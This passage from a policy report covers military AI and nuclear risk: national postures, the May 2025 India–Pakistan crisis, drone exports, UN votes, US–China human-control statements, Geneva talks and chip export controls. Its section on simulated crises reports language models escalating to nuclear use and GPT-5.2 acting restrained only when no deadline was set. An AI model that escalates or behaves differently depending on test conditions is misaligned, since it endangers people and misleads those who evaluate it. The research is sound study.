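| North Korea | about 60 | Claims AI guidance in a missile and a torpedo | No clear position |

France and Britain have made the strongest promises. In a 2022 joint paper with the United States, they promised to keep humans in control of informing a nuclear decision as well as executing it. The United States appears to have dropped this wider promise in June 2026. France and Britain could preserve it by explaining which of their own warning and planning systems it covers, which neither has done.

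India has explained who can decide to use its nuclear weapons but has said almost nothing about the role of software. Only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, and India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) reports that Indian officials have refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together. On other weapons, India told a UN meeting in May 2025 that human judgement is essential, then proposed excluding uncrewed vehicles from any rules.

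A retired Indian general, Prakash Menon, suggested in 2023 that India pledge never to let AI launch nuclear weapons autonomously. The pledge would require little change, since it fits India's existing policy. India has long stored its warheads apart from its missiles, but Kristensen and Korda think it may have begun to put a few warheads on a submarine, which could leave less time to discover a mistake.

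North Korea is harder to judge because it boasts about its weapons. In October 2026, a few weeks after Kim Jong Un called for more AI in weapons, it said it had tested a torpedo, the Zam-2.0, that uses AI for target detection and guidance, as Yeni Şafak's *North Korea tests AI-assisted torpedo system* reports. Kim's sister claimed that a hypersonic missile also used AI. State media did not explain what they meant by AI, and experts doubted that the weapons could pick out targets by themselves, according to the Associated Press' *North Korea says it tested new torpedo system with AI capabilities* (2026).

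A North Korean law of 2022 deserves more attention than the torpedo. It requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command. This probably means a standing order to officers rather than a computer program, but no other government has come as close to announcing a dead hand. The law gives South Korea and the United States a strong reason to keep even conventional strikes away from Kim's headquarters.

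### The India–Pakistan crisis of May 2025

India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since 1947, and their capitals are less than 700 kilometres apart. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in the Indian-controlled part of the region. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India bombed nine sites that it described as terrorist camps. Over the next three days, both countries sent more drones across the border than ever before. Pakistan said that it had shot down 25 Israeli-made Harop drones by 8 May. India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones in one night, apparently including Turkish ones.

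Drones let India and Pakistan retaliate without risking pilots' lives, which may have helped to limit the violence at first. They also wore down air defences. A swarm of cheap drones forces the defender to switch on radars and fire missiles, revealing their positions. India also used drones to attack radars directly, and each radar Pakistan lost would have reduced its warning of further Indian attacks.

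On 10 May India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at several air bases. One was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the centres that control Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile had a nuclear warhead. Geometry makes this plausible. A radar on the ground cannot see below the horizon, so the distance in kilometres at which it can detect a low-flying missile is about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of their heights in metres. For a radar on a 20-metre mast and a missile flying at 15 metres,

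4.1 × (√20 + √15) ≈ 34 km

A BrahMos missile travels at about 0.95 kilometres per second, so it would arrive 36 seconds after it appeared, while a Russian missile aimed at the United States takes around half an hour.

Su and colleagues think those seconds give Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI in its warning system. Software could identify the type of missile faster than an officer can and estimate where it was heading. But it could not tell whether the warhead was nuclear or conventional, because both countries have missiles that can carry either. Airborne radars, which can detect missiles from further away, would do more for Pakistan's safety than faster software, as would an agreement not to strike near nuclear command centres.

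Pakistan did not treat the strike as a nuclear attack. Its army announced a meeting of the body that oversees its nuclear weapons, the defence minister then denied that there was one, and a ceasefire began that afternoon. Kristensen and Korda believe that both sides deliberately kept the fighting conventional. The two countries had shown similar restraint in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. The same accident on 10 May 2025 would have looked like part of the attack, whereas the 2022 missile arrived alone and in peacetime.

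### Who sells drones, and to whom

The Harops in that crisis came from Israel, which has exported autonomous weapons for longer than any other country. Buyers of the Harop include India and Azerbaijan. Israel's older Harpy drone circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives at their source without further instructions. Israel sold Harpies to China in the 1990s. When the US government learned in 2004 that Israel was working on the Chinese drones again, it suspended some military cooperation in response. Israel passed a stricter export law in 2007, under which a company needs a licence from the defence ministry even to market a weapon abroad. American pressure can therefore influence Israeli sales, at least when the buyer is an American rival.

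More than 30 countries have ordered Türkiye's Bayraktar TB2, a remotely piloted drone that can drop small guided bombs. Its users include Ukraine, Azerbaijan, Ethiopia and Pakistan. The chairman of its manufacturer, Baykar, is President Erdoğan's son-in-law, and every sale needs government permission, so exports closely follow Turkish foreign policy. Another Turkish company makes the Kargu-2, a small attack drone. In 2021, UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used weapons of this type the year before, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer denied that the Kargu-2 attacks people without an operator's decision, and the investigators did not show that a drone had chosen a victim by itself.

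The main international agreement on such exports, the Missile Technology Control Regime, does little to limit autonomy because its thresholds concern payload and range, not how much a drone does without a human. Its 35 members, including Türkiye and Ukraine but not Israel or Iran, promise that they will only rarely export missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The TB2 carries 150 kilograms, well below the limit. Baykar's larger Akinci exceeds it, but Türkiye has sold that drone too, since each member makes its own export decisions.

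Suppliers of parts have had some influence. Canada stopped selling cameras for Turkey's TB2 drone after Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2020. Turkish industry developed a replacement camera, and Canada lifted its ban in 2024.

Iran has spread its drones most widely among states and groups under sanctions. It has armed the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon, and in 2022 it began to supply Russia with the Shahed-136, which flies up to about 2,000 kilometres to coordinates set before launch. Russia then bought the design. Leaked documents describe a deal worth about $1.75 billion for 6,000 drones, to be built largely at a factory in Tatarstan. That is roughly $290,000 each, including technology and equipment. Russia later enabled some of the drones to recognise targets by fitting them with cameras and Nvidia modules of the same family as the one in the V2U.

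Governments cannot take back a drone design once it has spread. UN restrictions on Iranian arms exports came back into force in September 2025, but Russia and China reject them, and Russia no longer needs Iranian deliveries. By the end of 2025 the United States had sent its own copy of Iran's Shahed drone to the Middle East. Russia may now pass drone technology on, since analysts suspect it is helping North Korea with weapons in return for the troops that North Korea sent to fight Ukraine.

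Ukraine has the most experience with AI-guided drones but until recently sold almost none abroad, because after the invasion it stopped nearly all weapons exports to supply its own army. In September 2025 Zelensky announced that Ukraine would begin controlled exports of weapons it could spare, partly to pay for making more. Ukraine's partners may want its data even more than its drones. By late 2024 one Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of battlefield video, which developers can use to train software to recognize tanks that are under trees, in smoke or half destroyed.

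In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the country would let allies train AI models on its combat data. Ukraine could set conditions on this access. For example, it could require partners to train their models on Ukrainian servers without copying the data, or forbid them to pass the finished software to other countries. It has more leverage to insist on such terms now than it will have once several allied armies have their own models.

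## What governments have agreed about human control of military AI

Most governments say people should stay in control of military AI, but as of early December 2026 they have signed no treaty that defines that control. The United States and China have made joint statements about it, the UN General Assembly has voted on it several times, and diplomats in Geneva have given themselves two more years to write rules for autonomous weapons.

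### Why people want human control

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Both are hard to do when the details of the attack are still unknown, and it is also hard to hold anyone responsible afterwards. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying she finds it morally repugnant that a machine could decide to take a human life.

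These arguments are mostly about protecting civilians. For catastrophic risk, the main benefit of involving a human is that people can doubt what they are told, as Petrov did in 1983. People are also slow, which gives the other side time to telephone. But an officer who has ten seconds and no way to check a recommendation provides neither benefit, so the kind of human involvement governments promise matters a great deal.

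### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested what might happen if language models made the decisions. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, eight fictional countries, each run by a copy of the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tried five models in three situations: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a neutral start with no crisis.

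All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and even from the neutral start. They tended to build up arms against one another. Nuclear strikes were rare, and most came from GPT-4-Base, which once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." This version of OpenAI's model lacks the usual training to be helpful and avoid harm, and no army would use it in that state.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much stronger models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. On every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced a move and then chose its actual move, so it could bluff. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

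In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, and some cases resulted from random accidents that Payne had built into the game. No model surrendered or met its opponent's demands, however badly it was losing.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended on whether the game had a deadline. In open-ended games it was restrained and lost every time. When it knew the game would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of its games. An official who tested it only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was cautious.

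Twenty out of 21 is too many to be chance, but the study's design could explain much of it. Payne gave the models a contest to win and many nuclear options, and the strikes were only simulated. He also had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with older OpenAI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed on particular actions and were sometimes more aggressive. Telling the models that the players were all pacifists, or all sociopaths, made little difference.

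The choice of model also matters. In 2025, CSIS put about 400 crisis scenarios to seven models, and some recommended escalation much more often than others. This work gives armed forces good reason not to let a model decide, and to test advisory models under the time pressure commanders would face. None of it gives a usable estimate of how a current model would behave in a real war.

### What Biden and Xi said about nuclear weapons

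Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes this from the White House statement and reports that China's official summary echoed it. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*. The two countries had held their first formal talks on AI that May, but were not believed to have discussed nuclear decisions then.

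Neither side gave up much by making the promise, because neither had said it wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons. The promise also covers only the decision to launch, not the warnings that inform it. Even so, both governments put the same commitment in writing, which they did not do after their next agreement on military AI.

### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next session due by November (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026, quoting the White House). They also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. But Trump told reporters that the United States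 was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and that he did not want to open up American AI to a rival he thought was at least a year behind.

A channel for AI incidents could be very useful. If a software fault made an American drone fire on a Chinese ship, a quick and believable explanation might prevent retaliation. But the channel would help only if the other government answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

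The two presidents went further in Shenzhen on 19 November, at least according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. He told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

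China's account is vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article does not quote him mentioning weapons or armed forces. Trump gave even less detail. At a White House briefing on 20 November, he said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails" but did not explain what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

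Bessent's word is the only public evidence that the understanding covered military AI. He was in the delegation, and Beijing's silence on the subject does not prove him wrong. According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Chinese account also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, although these are the main disputes between the two governments. But China could later deny having agreed to the military part without contradicting anything it has published.

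Even if Bessent's account is accurate, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as "major", what a human would have to do, or how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent also described the rule inconsistently, applying it first to "any" military decision and then only to major actions.

The word "major" matters most because a flash war would probably start with something small. An American drone near Taiwan might mistake jamming for an attack and fire at the ship responsible, and the ship's automatic defences might then shoot down every drone in range. Nobody would call either step a major military operation, so under the narrower version both machines could act alone, and leaders would decide what to do only after the battle had begun.

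The word "involved" is almost as loose. It covers a general who approves a plan days before the drones carry it out, and an officer who accepts every target the software proposes. The Pentagon and the PLA could probably both say they already comply.

Human control of military AI is harder to verify than missiles. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer considered an attack before approving it, and a software update can remove the need for that approval overnight. The two armed forces could keep tamper-proof records of who approved each attack and exchange the relevant ones after an incident. That would mean showing a rival how their systems work, which Trump has said he does not want to do.

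The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union may be a better model. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and sometimes hitting one another. The two navies agreed on specific behaviour, such as keeping clear of each other's formations and not simulating attacks, and met every year to discuss complaints. Neither had to reveal how its weapons worked, because each could see whether the other's ships kept their distance. The United States and China could make similar rules for drones, and Trump and Xi could discuss this when they meet in Miami in mid-December.

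### The three-leader summit

Later on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Their declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, supplies of refined fuel, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. It does not mention AI.

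The leaders reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan told Congress this in 1984 and repeated it with the Soviet Union in 1985 (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date, and announced no talks on limiting their arsenals. China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

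The sentence has done little to restrain governments in the past. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States issued it jointly in January 2022, and seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began to threaten nuclear use. The promised dialogue is more useful because officials could use it to discuss AI in early warning. Before the summit, the United States and China had a channel for discussing AI that did not include Russia. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level.

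### How states voted at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but the votes record governments' positions. In December 2025 the Assembly voted for the first time on AI in nuclear command. It demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The figures below are from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) and, for 2026, from Excélsior.

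| Resolution | For–against–abstained | Nuclear-armed states against | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Not against |
| Military AI in general, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Neither against nor abstaining |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Abstained |
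| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (committee vote) | 163–5–9 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Abstained |

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution on nuclear command. The UN's summary does not show whether the other three, China, India and Pakistan, supported it, abstained or stayed away. The only other states to vote against it were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, which have no nuclear weapons.

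The six states probably voted against the resolution because it covered whole command systems, which nuclear powers keep secret, and tied its demand for human control to the elimination of weapons they intend to keep. They may also have feared that a first resolution would lead to requests for information or inspection. Their votes don't show that they want to automate nuclear war, and Britain and France have promised more human control than almost any other state. But anyone trying to hold those two to their promises now has to explain why they voted against a similar commitment.

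The American position changed between administrations. In 2024 the United States voted for a resolution on military AI in general, and in 2025 it voted against a similar one that did little more than arrange three days of discussion in Geneva. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. This objection would apply to almost any UN work on AI but not to a deal between two presidents, which may be why Trump could announce guardrails with Xi a year later.

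More states supported action on autonomous weapons in 2026 than in 2025, even though the later resolution asked for more. In November 2025 the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, called on states to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The vote was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticised the text as too modest. On 29 October 2026 the same committee urged states to negotiate rules, and 163 voted in favour. Belarus and four nuclear-armed states voted against it.

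China has abstained both times. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think tank Ifri, quoted in Excélsior, calls this calculated ambiguity, since Beijing says it favours a binding agreement once conditions are ripe. It has also proposed a very narrow definition of the weapons to be banned. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates with no human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately and learns to exceed what its makers expected. A weapon would have to meet all five conditions, so any weapon that could be stopped after launch would fall outside the ban, and armies want that ability anyway.

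### The REAIM summits

Some governments have tried to agree on military AI outside the UN, which lets them publish a text without every country's consent. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific text, which called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. It therefore covered warning systems as well as the launch. The United States and Pakistan endorsed it, but China declined.

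At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the commitments, which were still voluntary. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, while the United States and China refused. Signatories affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-enabled weapons and promised clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They also agreed to share information about national oversight where security allowed.

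Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would be safer if all of them held back, but none wants to hold back while its rivals do not. This only partly explains the refusals, since the 2026 text would hardly have slowed anyone down, and testing a weapon before using it is in an army's own interest. Washington's dislike of international rules on AI probably mattered more than any particular clause.

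### Why the Geneva talks produced so little

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 members and separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade. Before their review conference of 16–20 November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on possible elements of a new instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

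The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a treaty. The United States had suggested five years of work on a non-binding text, whereas campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted the work finished in one year. According to The Guardian, as cited in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Russia obstructed tighter limits by dragging out the talks.

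Early on 21 November, after overnight negotiations, the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Anews reports that the expert group will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners were disappointed and that the UN disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal that year.

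The consensus rule favours states that are content with having no rules. The expert group's mandate was due to end in 2026, so a failed conference would have deprived treaty supporters of their main forum but taken away nothing that Russia or the United States wanted. Treaty supporters therefore had to accept weaker wording, though they got a deadline much closer to the one they wanted than to the one the United States wanted. Their opponents may have worried that a complete failure would push the subject into the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The consensus rule will apply again in 2028, so a single government will still be able to block whatever the experts write.

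### A treaty without the major powers, or a weak text with them

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the convention, as other governments did over landmines. In 1996 a review conference of the same convention agreed on only modest limits on landmines, and Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban, which they signed the next year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and many armies destroyed their stocks.

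The landmine ban weakened once some of its members felt threatened. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it so that they could mine their borders. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a worse precedent, because none of its 74 parties as of October 2025 has nuclear weapons.

Supporters can answer that a clear prohibition changes what soldiers and manufacturers regard as normal, and that a vague agreement may be worse than none because it makes existing practice look approved. The ICRC's proposal is clear enough to change what they regard as normal. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those designed or used to attack people directly, and it would restrict the rest. A company in a state that joined the treaty would have to stop making the banned weapons, even for export.

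But such a treaty would leave out most of the states that matter for catastrophic risk. The United States and Russia oppose binding rules. China, where most of the parts for small drones are made, has abstained. Among the main drone exporters, Israel voted against the December 2025 resolution, and Türkiye and Iran abstained. Ukraine is the exception, since LB.ua lists it among the states that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one.

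A text that the major powers accept can work if it is precise. In 1995 the convention's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. The ban was easy to accept because blinding lasers were not very useful and armies could keep lasers for other purposes. Autonomy is far more useful than blinding lasers and much harder to separate from ordinary software.

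The treaty looks like the better choice for protecting civilians in ordinary wars, because it could bind many armies and arms makers even if the largest stayed out. A modest agreement that includes the United States, China and Russia would do more to reduce the risk of nuclear war, provided that it covers particular acts, such as flying armed drones close to another nuclear power's forces. Neither version of the Geneva instrument would cover the software that warns of a nuclear attack or advises a president, because the convention applies only to conventional weapons. The nuclear powers would have to agree on rules for that software among themselves. The three largest could use the dialogue promised in Shenzhen, once it has a date, or the P5 process, a forum on nuclear issues that also includes Britain and France.

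## The Netherlands and Japan: the makers of chipmaking machines

The Netherlands and Japan matter because a handful of their manufacturers make machines and materials that every advanced chip plant needs. Neither country has nuclear weapons or a leading AI developer. When the United States stops selling AI chips to China, China can try to make more of its own, and its success depends partly on what the Dutch and Japanese governments allow it to buy.

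### How lithography machines print a chip

A lithography machine uses light to project the pattern on a plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. Another machine washes away part of the photoresist to reveal the pattern, and an etching tool cuts the pattern into the layer underneath. A plant repeats these steps dozens of times to build one chip.

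The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The narrowest line in a dense pattern that a single exposure can print is roughly

width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. The factor k depends on the rest of the process, and a good plant can get it down to about 0.3. ASML's best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). They keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an aperture of 0.33.

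Immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

A plant without EUV machines can still make finer chips by exposing the same layer more than once. In the simplest version, it prints every second line, then shifts the pattern and prints the lines in between. Two exposures can halve the spacing between lines, and four can halve it again. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips with repeated DUV exposures.

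The drawback is waste. Each exposure has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and each adds steps at which a speck of dust or a small misalignment can ruin the chip. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of chips that work, at about 40 per cent with this method, compared with a usual 80 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. If a layer takes four exposures instead of one, and half as many chips work, the number of exposures for each good chip rises by a factor of

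4 × 80 ÷ 40 = 8

The method also has a limit. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the machines they have.

### What Germany and Japan supply

ASML depends on two German companies for its EUV machines. Trumpf makes the laser, which hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a hot gas that gives off EUV light. Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors that guide this light, because glass lenses would absorb it. The German government could therefore hold up new EUV machines for any country. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked the German government to keep Zeiss's optical parts out of China, and CSIS describes that government as reluctant.

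Other parts come from the United States, where an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes light sources for both kinds of machine.

Japan's strength is spread over many more steps. Tokyo Electron dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop the pattern, and it is also a large maker of etching tools. Screen Holdings leads in cleaning equipment. Nikon is the only established maker of immersion lithography machines besides ASML. Japanese companies also produce most of the world's advanced photoresists and about half of its silicon wafers. American companies compete with Japan in etching, but a chip plant would struggle to replace Japanese photoresist. Photoresist keeps for only months, so chipmakers can't stockpile it for years as they can machines.

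Japan tried to use this power against South Korea in 2019, when it began to require individual licences for exports of photoresists and two other chipmaking materials. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis that found Japanese companies responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. The restriction applied only to goods leaving Japan, so the subsidiaries could supply South Korean customers freely.

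### From a lapsed licence to the 2023 arrangement

According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, China's first EUV machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale under the rules of the time. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials reportedly showed the Dutch classified intelligence. In 2019 the Dutch government let ASML's export licence lapse, so the machine never left the Netherlands.

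The Dutch also had their own reasons to restrict exports. In October 2020 an internal defence ministry memo concluded that more exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO member more likely to face advanced weapons one day. But it also stressed that the request came from the country's most important security partner. It is hard to tell how far the Dutch would have gone without American pressure.

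Chinese manufacturers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy. The United States imposed its own chip controls in October 2022 and reached an arrangement with the Netherlands and Japan in early 2023. The three governments never published its terms. In March the Dutch said they would require licences for the most advanced DUV machines, and Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Neither country named China, and Japan's trade minister said he did not have one particular country in mind.

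Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, which gave Chinese plants months to stock up. China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

The new rules also had gaps. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told the Senate that Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help advanced Chinese chip plants, that neither government was restricting sales to named buyers, and that Dutch and Japanese companies could still supply China's own toolmakers. Reuters reported that Japan would not presume that licence applications should be denied.

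In late 2023 Washington filled one gap itself by requiring American licences for some sales to China of two older ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, on the grounds that they contain American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government put both models under its own licensing, and ASML announced that it would apply to the Dutch government for licences instead of to Washington. The Dutch regained the decision over these sales, but only by adopting a restriction that Washington wanted.

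The Netherlands, Japan and Germany have all added equipment to their export control lists since then. Germany added tools for inspecting and etching wafers in July 2024, and German officials told CSIS that they wanted to align their rules with the American ones. In April 2025, Dutch controls on some measuring and testing equipment took effect, and Japan added controls on more than a dozen further items.

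### What each government may lawfully control

EU member states can add goods to their national control lists on grounds of public security or human rights, and Japan can do so under a trade law from 1949. The table, based on the CSIS study of early 2025, shows how limited their powers are beyond that.

| Type of control | United States | Netherlands and Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods outside the joint international lists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
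| Sales to named buyers | Yes | Only through EU sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Unlisted goods for a particular use | Yes, including advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction, military uses and surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Services, such as repairs | Yes, including help for advanced Chinese chip plants | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction |
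| Goods made abroad with the country's technology | Yes | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

Services matter most in the present dispute. An American engineer needs a licence to help an advanced Chinese chip plant because the Commerce Department decided in 2022 that such help could support weapons of mass destruction. CSIS found no ally that interprets its own law this way. EU sanctions would give the Dutch another way to restrict such help, but every member state would have to agree to them.

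The Dutch government can still make repairs difficult by refusing export licences for some of the spare parts that many repairs need. CSIS mentions an allegation that the government declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply parts for them. If it did, the effect was limited. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, published in June 2026, reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in advanced Chinese plants, even models that they would no longer allow anyone to sell there. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials are not allowed to do this work.

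CSIS concludes that a lack of legal powers does not fully explain why allies have moved more slowly than Washington. The Netherlands and Japan both acted under existing laws in 2023, once they had decided to.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would pressure allies to adopt American restrictions by threatening to impose them if the allies refuse. Senators from both parties introduced it in April, alongside a House version.

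The bill would ban sales of certain machines to anywhere in China, including every immersion DUV machine and tools for making the vertical connections in stacked memory. Foreign companies' existing plants in China would be exempt. The bill would also cut off particular Chinese plants from almost any chipmaking equipment or part containing American technology. The Senate text covers all the plants of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the plants of Chinese toolmakers, and any other Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips.

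Washington would first have to negotiate. If an ally had not adopted equivalent rules by the deadline, the Commerce Department would extend American rules to that country's exports. It could do this by claiming authority over any machine with an American component, however small, or by forbidding the use of American components in machines for China. ASML would find it hard to refuse because it has factories and major customers in the United States.

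The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version that went through committee, is softer in several ways.

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House committee text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Deadline if Trump signed on 31 December 2026 | 30 May 2027, or 28 August if extended | 28 August 2027, or 27 October if extended |
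| Servicing at covered plants | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | Licence needed, with no policy of refusal |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House text has the stricter fallback, under which American rules would apply unless officials certified that every ally had complied. Under the Senate text, the rules would apply only if officials certified that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security, so an administration that disliked the law might never certify this.

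When congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the act into the annual defence bill, they also changed the rule on servicing. Eastland reports that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas earlier provisions would have banned this servicing altogether. The permission requirement resembles the House text. Hindustan Times gives the deadline as eight months, which also matches the House version. As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the final wording.

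A licence rule could still work as a ban if the Commerce Department refused every application. The department could also approve routine repairs but refuse upgrades that improve a machine's precision, or approve work only at plants that make ordinary chips. The effect on China's AI industry depends on which of these the department chooses, and it could change its policy later without asking Congress.

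### The case against the bill and the sponsors' answer

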